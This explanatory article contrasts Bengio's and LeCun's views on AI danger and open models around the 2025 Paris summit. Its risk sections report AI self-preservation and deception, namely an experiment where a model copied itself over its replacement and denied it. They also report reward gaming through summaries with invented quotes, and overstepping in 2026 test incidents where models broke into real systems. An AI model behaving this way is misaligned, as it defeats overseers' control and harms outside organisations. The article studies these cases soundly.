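# Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

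## Who are Bengio and LeCun, and what did they do in Paris?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that France and India hosted at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023) and in Seoul (2024). It ended with the Paris statement, a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, came to Paris for the summit with opposite messages.

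Bengio had just published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task and includes the models behind chatbots. He warned in particular of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, thought existing systems were far from human-level AI, which would match people across most mental tasks. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term LeCun rejects. He worried that governments would restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though their developers may withhold the training data and code.

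### Two careers in deep learning

Both men made their names in deep learning, the training of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, example by example, until the output improves. For years most computer scientists thought little of the approach. According to the ITPro profile *Who is Yann LeCun?*, Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist in Toronto, kept working on it with Canadian government money. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for what the Collège de France's biography of LeCun calls "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks.

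LeCun was born in 1960 in a small town north of Paris, earned a doctorate in Paris in 1987, and went to Toronto to work under Hinton. He joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988 and developed convolutional networks there. These networks scan an image with small reusable filters and became a standard tool of computer vision. He became a professor at New York University in 2003. In 2013 he founded Facebook's research laboratory, FAIR, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to his speaker biography at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. He has since left to chair his own company, AMI Labs.

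Bengio stayed in academia, as a professor at the Université de Montréal. He founded Mila, an AI institute in the same city, and was still directing it in February 2025. In the 1990s he worked with LeCun on neural networks that read handwriting. In the early 2000s he and his colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text, an idea that led fairly directly to the large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Bengio had helped to invent this kind of system, but by the time of the summit he feared it, and LeCun thought it was a dead end.

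Both men came to Paris with institutional ties. LeCun's employer, Meta, gave its Llama models away for download, so it had a commercial stake in the argument about openness. Bengio was chairing a report that the British government had launched and staffed.

### The split of 2023 and 2024

Bengio says he became alarmed about AI when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun signed neither. Extinction is an extreme case of catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Catastrophic risks that threaten humanity's survival or future are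 called existential risks. That June, Bengio and LeCun debated whether AI research poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Most of the audience agreed with Bengio's side both before and after the debate, though LeCun's side gained a little support.

The two disagreements that Bengio and LeCun brought to Paris, over extinction risk and openness, were well over a year old. *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, from The Peak, describes how LeCun used a Facebook post in October 2023 to ask experts who did not believe in AI extinction threats to speak up, and how Bengio answered him there. They were soon arguing about openness as well. Bengio granted that nobody could reduce the risk to zero, but argued that restricting access to powerful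 systems would limit the harm, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. LeCun signed a letter telling President Biden that AI should not be "under the control of a select few corporate entities". In 2024 Bengio supported and LeCun opposed California's bill SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. LeCun objected partly because he expected the bill to burden open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

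### How the safety report came about

LeCun mocked the Bletchley summit before it opened, saying the British prime minister had "Existential Fatalistic Risk from AI Delusion". Bengio's mandate for *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out of the same summit. In the report, Bengio writes that it was commissioned through a resolution by 30 countries and representatives of the European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN). An interim version went to the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the full report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the leaders met in Paris.

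The AI safety report was modeled on the work of the UN's climate panel, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Governments approve the summaries of climate reports line by line, but the British government agreed that the scientists on the AI report should have complete independence, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, each nominated one member of the advisory panel but none of the other contributors. Mila's description of all 96 contributing experts as government nominees is therefore too broad. The panel included China's nominee and an official of the US Department of Commerce. The writing group and the senior advisers came mostly from universities and research institutes. They included Hinton, but also Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton,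 who are well known for doubting predictions of imminent AI catastrophe. Meta was among the companies that reviewed the draft.

The experts examined what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist to reduce them. They wrote that the report "does not recommend specific policies" and that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". They also added a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. The disclaimer matters because Bengio spoke in Paris both as the report's chair and for himself, and much of what made news was what he said for himself.

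### The week in Paris

French officials used the word "summit" loosely. The government's press release, *France 2030* (2025), dates the event from 6 to 11 February, including two days of science at the start and a business day at Station F, a start-up campus, at the end. Those dates put a remark that LeCun made to scientists on Thursday 6 February "at the summit", which partly explains why press reports place nearly the same lines of his at different events.

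On that Thursday, 6 February, both men spoke, in different places. LeCun was at "AI, Science and Society", a conference on the École polytechnique campus at Palaiseau, south-west of the city. The organisers counted more than 3,800 attendees, according to *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), from Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The institute's programme, *AI, Science and Society*, lists him in a plenary session from 5 pm with Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine-learning researcher. At 6.10 pm he joined a fireside chat with Schölkopf, the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan and the mathematician Stéphane Mallat. Correia, who followed the day online, names the same four panellists in *AI, Science, and Society*.

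*Are We All Wrong About AI?*, published by the business school HEC Paris, is the fullest account of what LeCun said there. He told the audience that nobody would reach human intelligence "by training AI on text alone", and advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. He said a machine would need a world model, an internal model that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. He also defended open-source AI, saying that keeping the science secret "would be a huge mistake". He feared that governments might be tempted to outlaw the release of open models after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable open-weight model had shaken stock markets in January.

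He had allies at the conference. Jordan had opened it by attacking the "Silicon Valley Fever Dream" of ever larger models, and told the audience that talk of imminent AGI was "hype and hysteria", as Dawn reported in *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025). But participants also took safety seriously. The OECD's calendar lists a session the next morning, organised with Britain's AI Safety Institute, on what level of risk should trigger action against an advanced model.

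Bengio, meanwhile, presented the safety report at the École normale supérieure (ENS). The news agency AFP covered the talk in a story that The Sun Malaysia ran as *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. Bengio said that evidence of new dangers, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was steadily appearing. In the longer term he feared that people could lose control of AI systems moved by "their own will to survive". LeCun saw DeepSeek as a victory for open research, but Bengio said it had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety". He then went well beyond what the 96 experts had signed, calling for heavier international regulation and saying he was most scared that "humanity could disappear within 10 years". This was his own fear, though a reader of the AFP headline could easily take it for a finding of the report.

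On Friday 7 February, Bengio followed LeCun to Palaiseau. The organisers scheduled his plenary lecture for the afternoon, after Jordan and before the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Philippe Aghion. A master's student who attended wrote an account that survives in a Chinese repost on NetEase, *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*. According to the student, Bengio built his lecture around the safety report and then joined Allen, Brynjolfsson and Aghion for the closing roundtable. The student's paraphrases are too loose to quote, but the order of events matches the official programme.

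Bengio and LeCun appeared a day apart in Paris, and the programme has no session with both men. Their "clash" there took place through separate talks and interviews, though they had debated each other in Toronto in 2023. The organisers' write-up, published on the day the leaders arrived, quotes LeCun on building "a true representation of the world" and leaves Bengio out.

Bengio also gave a keynote at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held on those two days at the OECD's headquarters in the west of Paris. He spoke about the scientific benefits of AI and the risks of autonomous agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. ICT4Peace, an organisation that took part, lists Hinton, Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the other main speakers. The participants largely shared Bengio's concern, much as those at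 Palaiseau on the Thursday had largely shared LeCun's views.

The leaders met at the Grand Palais on Monday 10 and Tuesday 11 February. LeCun said there that "governments should support open source AI", according to *Meta's head of AI*, an article on the German technology site Heise. The article also covers a party around that time for the tenth anniversary of FAIR's Paris laboratory. Meta had invited the reporter to the party and paid the fare. LeCun told guests that "the future of AI will not be generative AI", meaning systems that produce text or images by prediction. He had made the same argument at Palaiseau. His harshest criticism was of Silicon Valley, which he said had "an inappropriate superiority complex".

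LeCun's best-known insults to the safety camp come from other occasions. In a 2024 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete BS". He used the word "preposterous" in an interview with TIME before an award ceremony in Dubai, which OODAloop excerpted in *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open Source, and AI Risk*. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying at the 2026 VivaTech trade fair in Paris that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs. During the summit week, he spent more effort describing what LLMs lack and arguing for openness than ridiculing people who feared extinction.

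Bengio had a testy public exchange that week with Fu Ying, a former Chinese official now at Tsinghua University, who complained that tensions with the United States were hindering work on AI safety. Silicon UK reported the exchange in *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*.

On the Tuesday, while the summit continued at the Grand Palais, Bengio presented the report again, this time at a law firm. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique organised the event with Microsoft and Impact AI, and Van de Blankevoort (2025) summarised it in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*. Bengio told the audience that the report "doesn't make any recommendations". He described recent experiments in which an AI system read that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself over the replacement, and then denied doing so. He said companies were investing too little in preventing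 such behaviour because competition pushed them towards capability. He thought that legal liability might change their incentives, though this suggestion was again his own and not the report's. In a post on X about the summit, which Axios quoted in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), he wrote that the science called for leaders to take the risks much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity".

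## How serious and how near is the danger from advanced AI?

Researchers have documented some of the risks that Bengio wanted leaders to take more seriously much better than others. Some were already harming people when the summit opened. Loss of control, which drew the headlines, had never happened, and experts disagreed about whether it ever would.

### What the 2025 report found

Bengio's International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use means using AI to do harm deliberately, through voice-cloning fraud, fake sexual images, propaganda, hacking, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cause unintended harms, from false medical advice and biased decisions to loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and include job losses, damage to privacy, and the dependence of whole industries on a few companies'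 models.

Fraud, fake sexual images, bias and unreliable answers were already well-established problems, but the evidence on weapons was newer and thinner. In some experiments an AI system wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium". But the experts noted that making such a weapon would still take a lot of skill and resources, and that governments keep much of the relevant research secret.

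Experts broadly agreed that existing AI could not escape human control. Some thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted governments to prepare because the harm could be so great. The risk depends on whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, and on whether they would then do it. The report lists ten capabilities that might suffice in some combination, including deception, hacking, self-copying and the ability to develop better AI. Tests of o1, then OpenAI's newest system, had found rudimentary forms of several. The experts thought AI was unlikely to acquire enough of these capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, which they could not rule out.

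A system might turn such abilities against the people in charge of it because someone instructed it to, but researchers worry more about misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of both developers and users. In one experiment, people with little time graded an AI system's summaries of texts. Training on those grades led the system to write more convincing but less accurate summaries, which included invented quotations.

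Stuart Russell has also summed up a theoretical argument for the danger: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and the same is true of most other goals. Mathematical models lend this argument some support. But the experts cautioned that key models wrongly assume a system is equally likely to draw any lesson from its training, and that researchers cannot yet directly observe what "goals" an AI system has. Researchers had seen AI systems hide their misalignment mainly in artificial experiments, like the one on self-copying that Bengio described at the law firm.

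Governments therefore face what the experts called an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them no time to prepare. Companies and governments can reduce the dilemma by deciding beforehand which findings will trigger which precautions, or by making developers show that a model is safe before releasing it. How much the dilemma matters depends on how suddenly AI can improve.

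In a note at the front of the report, Bengio discussed OpenAI's o3 model, whose test results were announced after the report was written. It had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach. He took this as a sign that progress might stay fast or speed up, but said nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world. He was less guarded outside the report. At the ENS he spoke of systems with a will to survive, and in October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that building machines far smarter than people, with "their own preservation goals", would be "like creating a competitor to humanity", as Fortune reported. He worries that companies racing each other will build such machines.

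### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun told his Paris audience that LLMs would not get that far. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, transcribes part of the talk. LeCun called his alternative AMI, a system that would learn a world model from sensory input, remember, plan and reason, and be "controllable and safe by design". He thought fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to discourage LLMs from giving harmful answers, was a poor substitute for this.

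LeCun has since backed up his claim about text with arithmetic, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. He rounds this to 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet and would take a person thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second. That makes 115 terabytes, so a small child has taken in as much raw data through the eyes alone as the largest models take from text.

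But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, while people write text to convey something. Children born blind also grow up with human intelligence. The arithmetic shows that text leaves out a huge supply of data about the physical world, but not that human-level AI needs that data. Developers also no longer train only on text. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), LeCun acknowledged in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs learn from images and video too, but maintained that they still lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect.

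Another of his criticisms has held up less well. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he argued that LLMs cannot think at length because they spend a fixed amount of computation on every response, however hard the question. But Bengio's note on o3 described how developers were getting better results by letting a trained model use more computation on a given problem.

According to Digital Watch, LeCun also thought human-level AI was possible within five to ten years, though probably with designs other than LLMs. He is reassured even on that timeline because he expects human-level AI to come gradually, from a different kind of system, and expects engineers to make that system safe. He is more sceptical about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that when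 asked in Delhi in February 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun also argues that LLMs must fail at long tasks because they produce answers piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. If every step carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, the chance of getting through *n* steps is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500.

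The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every task. Suppose instead that a system makes no errors in half of its tasks and errs at 2% of the steps in the other half. It still averages 1% per step, but it completes about half of all 500-step tasks. The calculation also leaves no room for correction. If a system checks each step, catches most of its errors and redoes those steps, its chances improve enormously:

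| Share of errors caught and redone | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

AI's record in 2026 looks much more like the lower rows of the table than the top one. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In both fields, a computer can easily check much of the work, using a proof checker to find invalid steps or tests to find broken code.

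LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. Outside these fields, he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026, current AI merely reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He explained that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is much less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He also said that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do untrained (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). The ability to check and redo work explains this contrast at least as well as predictability does, because a robot that drops a plate cannot redo the step.

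This exception matters a great deal for judging the danger, because hacking is software work and so is much of developing better AI. Both are on the 2025 report's list of capabilities that might let a system undermine human control. An AI system that is very bad at washing dishes could still do great damage on a computer network.

### Two designs for safer AI

LeCun and Bengio both want to replace today's LLM agents with something safer. LeCun told the Seoul audience that a system acting in the real or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody can ensure that it acts safely. His "objective-driven" AI would make these predictions with a world model, score each predicted outcome, and choose the actions that score best within built-in guardrails. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would estimate how probable statements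 are, given the evidence. Operators could place it between an agent and the outside world to estimate the chance that each proposed action does harm and block the risky ones.

Suppose a company tests its security by asking an AI system to break into the company's network and find a hidden file, without touching anyone else's machines.

An objective-driven system would try out many plans in its world model. It would favor plans that got closer to the file, and the guardrail would rule out any plan predicted to affect an outside machine. The user could not talk the system out of this limit, because the limit is part of how it chooses. But if the world model mistook a stranger's server for part of the test, a plan that affected that server would still pass the guardrail. The engineers might also write the limit badly, for instance by leaving an address off the list of forbidden ones. A system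 that searches hard for the plan that best meets its objective will tend to find such gaps.

With Bengio's design, a separate agent, perhaps an ordinary LLM, would propose logging in to a server. The Scientist AI, which would have no goal involving the file, might estimate from the evidence a 20% chance that the server belongs to a stranger, and would block the login. This design handles uncertainty better than an objective-driven system that acted on its single best guess, which would log in. But the estimate could be badly wrong where evidence is thin, or where the agent makes a harmful action look harmless. Small risks also compound, as in LeCun's argument against LLMs. If the Scientist AI allowed any action with less than a 0.1% chance of harm, 500 independent actions just under that threshold would together carry a risk of about 39%. The company would also have to keep the Scientist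 AI switched on even when it slowed the work down.

Both designs need an accurate model of the world, and both are still research projects. They differ mainly in whether the system has a goal. LeCun would give it a goal and constrain how it acts. Bengio fears that a sufficiently capable system with a goal would look for ways around the constraints, as Russell's coffee machine would.

### The break-ins of 2026

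In February 2026 Bengio and his colleagues published a second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with much the same three classes of risk. They wrote that general-purpose AI was already causing harm: people had used it to deceive and defraud, systems had produced harmful outputs through errors and unexpected behaviour, and AI was affecting jobs, information and cybersecurity. But they repeated that the evidence varied considerably between risks, and cautioned that including a risk in the report did not mean it was likely or severe.

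That summer, AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests, much as in the example above. In July Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of Irregular, an outside testing company, left them connected. The three incidents spanned six runs, according to TechSpot, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

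LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about these incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Much of this is right, since Anthropic had asked its models to break into machines and admitted a "failure of operational security".

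But leaky sandboxes do not fully explain the incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved in a misaligned way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. A human tester who saw signs of having strayed into a stranger's network ought to stop. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, so they are not examples of the hidden misalignment that worries Bengio most. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

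LeCun's explanation is even weaker for a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute's testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). LeCun could reply that connecting a model to the internet without its usual safeguards was itself bad design. But he argued in Seoul that a system that cannot predict the consequences of its actions cannot be relied on to act safely, and he says LLMs lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect. By that standard, companies are already using unsafe agents, and better sandboxes would only limit the damage.

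These incidents are evidence that capable models sometimes do serious things that nobody intended and that their developers do not always prevent. None of them was loss of control as the 2025 experts defined it, because none left a system beyond human control.

### Where the two men stand now

LeCun has not softened his view since Paris. He told Forlini he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In May 2026 he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said they were making some high-school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In Seoul he dismissed AI takeover as science fiction. He said developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, although in Paris he had criticised LLMs for relying on fine-tuning for safety. He added that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building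 jet aircraft.

LeCun also argued in Seoul that AI improves gradually, in many fields at once, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. If he is right, the evidence dilemma is less severe, because warnings will come in time for people to act on them, provided they recognise them. The break-ins of 2026 look like an early warning, but he treats them as ordinary security failures.

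By January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic that a technical solution exists (Fortune, 2026), which brings him slightly closer to LeCun. He is pursuing one at LawZero, his non-profit research organisation. He does not think technology alone will be enough, because people could misuse even a safe method for political ends. He says leaders at the main AI companies have told him they share many of his concerns, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He has given LawZero a board of prominent advisers, partly to help decide whom to work with and how to keep its research from becoming "a tool of domination".

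## Should powerful AI models be released openly?

LeCun and Bengio disagree about openness partly because they disagree about danger. Letting anyone download a model does little harm if AI is about as risky as other software, but a developer may badly want to withdraw a model that could help someone kill on a large scale. Some of LeCun's reasons for openness, however, would hold even if AI were quite dangerous.

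### LeCun's case for open models

At Palaiseau, LeCun argued first that openness speeds up research. When a laboratory shares its models and code, people elsewhere improve them, and the laboratory can use the improvements. He cited R1, which DeepSeek had released that January, as proof that Meta was right to share Llama and that open models were "overtaking slowly but surely" the closed ones, HEC Paris reported. He feared a ban on open models because a country that keeps its science secret loses this outside help and risks falling behind. He later told an audience that 12 of the 13 people who built the first Llama worked in Paris, and that "ideas can pop up from anywhere", according to Digital Watch.

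He also argued that a few companies on the American west coast or in China should not control culture and knowledge. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Every assistant has biases, so he wants people to have a wide choice of assistants, as with newspapers. Most countries cannot afford to train their own from scratch, but they could adapt an open one.

Events have strengthened this second argument. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, which LeCun compared to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). No government could have cut people off from a model they had already downloaded.

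Neither argument shows that developers should release every model. Researchers can learn a lot from published methods without the weights, and a country could build a decent assistant in its own language from a model a year behind the best. LeCun answers that "people will just use the best system that's around", so open models have to compete with the best systems.

### Training one model in many countries

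LeCun wants many countries to train a single model together. He described the plan in a June 2026 keynote at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). Each partner would digitise and keep its own cultural material, train a copy of the shared model on that material using its own computers, and send the others only the changed parameters.

The partners would then combine their parameters, for example by averaging them, and start the next round from the result. If a parameter started at 0.50 and training moved it to 0.56 in India and 0.52 in Japan, both countries would continue from 0.54. After many rounds, the model would have learned from both countries' archives without either country seeing the other's.

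LeCun says he promoted this idea for almost three years but could not persuade Meta's leaders to take a major role. After leaving the company, he helped start Project Tapestry, which held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026 with participants from Europe, Asia and the Gulf. The project will train an LLM, despite his doubts about the long-term potential of LLMs. He thinks the model could outperform closed ones and hopes to have it in production by early 2027.

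The plan has weaknesses. Partners would have to exchange enormous sets of parameters over long distances. Those parameters can reveal passages the model has memorised, so keeping the data at home does not fully protect it. Every partner would also hold a complete copy, so no single owner could withhold the finished model if tests showed it was dangerous.

### Meta's interest and Llama's licence

When LeCun spoke in Paris, Meta stood to gain from releasing its models openly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, said that a company that releases a model may see its tools become the industry standard, and that it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products for free and hire engineers who already know its technology. Meta also made its money from advertising, so it gave up little by not charging for Llama.

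Critics dispute whether Llama was open source. An open source licence, as the experts defined it, lets anyone use, study, modify and share a model for any purpose. Llama's licence prohibited some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Meta's Laurent Solly acknowledged in 2025 that the definition of open source AI was still debated, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty*. The initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, holds that Llama does not qualify. Llama's licence weakens LeCun's argument about control, because a country that built on the model had to accept Meta's terms. The licence makes little difference to safety, since a criminal who has the weights can ignore it.

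Meta has since lost its place as the leading American supplier of open models. By December 2026, the best American open model came from Amazon, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). LeCun has said that Meta is "rethinking its strategy" on openness, French Tech Journal reported. Amazon may lead because Meta now keeps its strongest models to itself, or just because Meta's models are weaker. The best open models overall are now Chinese, which is awkward for LeCun because he wants neither American nor Chinese companies to control access to knowledge, though users can at least modify a Chinese model they have downloaded.

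### When a released model turns out to be dangerous

The International AI Safety Report supported much of LeCun's case. It cited an estimate that Google spent $191 million on computing alone to train one Gemini model, far more than most universities or small countries could pay. Open weights let speakers of a minority language adapt a model to it, and let many more researchers look for flaws. The report gave less support to the idea that openness prevents concentrated power. It said openness would probably increase competition among companies that build applications, but might strengthen the big developers that train the underlying models.

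Their main worry was misuse. Developers train both open and closed models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove these safeguards or train the model further for a harmful purpose.

Suppose researchers discover, a month after a model's release, that it is very good at helping people break into hospital networks. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, search its records for customers who made them, and close their accounts. It can then give every user a corrected version. The developer of an open model can also publish a correction and ask the websites that host the old version to delete it. That would stop many casual users, but criminals would keep their copies, and even the largest Llama 3.1 model fits on a USB stick. Some honest companies would also never get round to replacing the old version in their products.

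Open and closed models differ less when the flaw is something like bad medical advice, because most users want that corrected. Outsiders may also find a flaw sooner if they can examine the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps its advantage only while the weights stay secret, and weights can leak, as those of Llama 3.1 reportedly did before Meta released it.

An open developer can take precautions before release. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code and reduced it before publishing the weights. But others might train the ability back in, and in 2025 the experts considered methods of preventing such tampering immature.

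### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The experts reported broad agreement that governments should judge openness by this standard. Marginal risk varies with the type of harm. In an early study, people using 2023 chatbots found information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people who had only the internet. But the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a large increase in fake sexual images, including images of children.

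The standard can also mislead if people compare each model only with the previous one. Suppose each new open model lets 5% more people carry out some attack than the last one. No single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases more than two and a half times as many people can carry it out. The experts therefore wrote that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk they will tolerate in total. Better defences can offset some of the added risk.

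Even if a closed model can already write attack code, releasing an equally capable open model adds to what attackers can do, unless they can get past the closed developer's safeguards.

### What DeepSeek showed

Bengio would restrict access to powerful systems, as he argued in 2023. He shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power, which is partly why LawZero has its board, but he wants international regulation and independent oversight to guard against it. His approach leaves the strongest models with a few companies, so it depends on regulators being able to control those companies, while LeCun's depends on defenders being able to cope with the models other people have downloaded.

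Raschka's figures help to test the two men's opposite readings of R1, as a victory for open research or as a spur to a less safe race. He takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and looks back to the day when a publicly available closed model first did as well. These are the lags he found for five models at release, from the oldest to the newest:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
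|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Open models have therefore stayed within months of the best closed ones without overtaking them, and R1 was further behind than Llama had been. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten on tests with private questions. The real gap may therefore be wider, since developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

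These figures cannot show how much openness itself sped up progress. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, linked DeepSeek's R1 to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers can also distill closed models, so DeepSeek's success does not prove that it needed its rivals' openness.

Bengio's reading of R1 is plausible but hard to separate from the race among closed developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index in October 2026. If either company had spent an extra three months on safety tests, the other could have pulled ahead, with or without open models.

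### Attackers with cheap open models

The gap is also how long defenders have before anyone can run a model as capable as today's best closed ones. It seems somewhat longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models' cybersecurity skills for Epoch AI in October 2026 and found that the best open one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Software companies with access to the closed models can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. The estimate cannot show whether they do so, or how many attackers get access to closed models in the meantime.

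Some attackers evidently use open models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the lower costs of attacks largely to widely available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to models over the internet. The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that the tools did not give a typical attacker new capabilities.

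The NCSC's statement is good evidence that criminals use open models in real attacks. It does not show how much risk open models add, because some of those criminals might have used resellers of closed models instead. However, a closed developer can shut down a reseller's accounts when it finds them, but nobody can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded.

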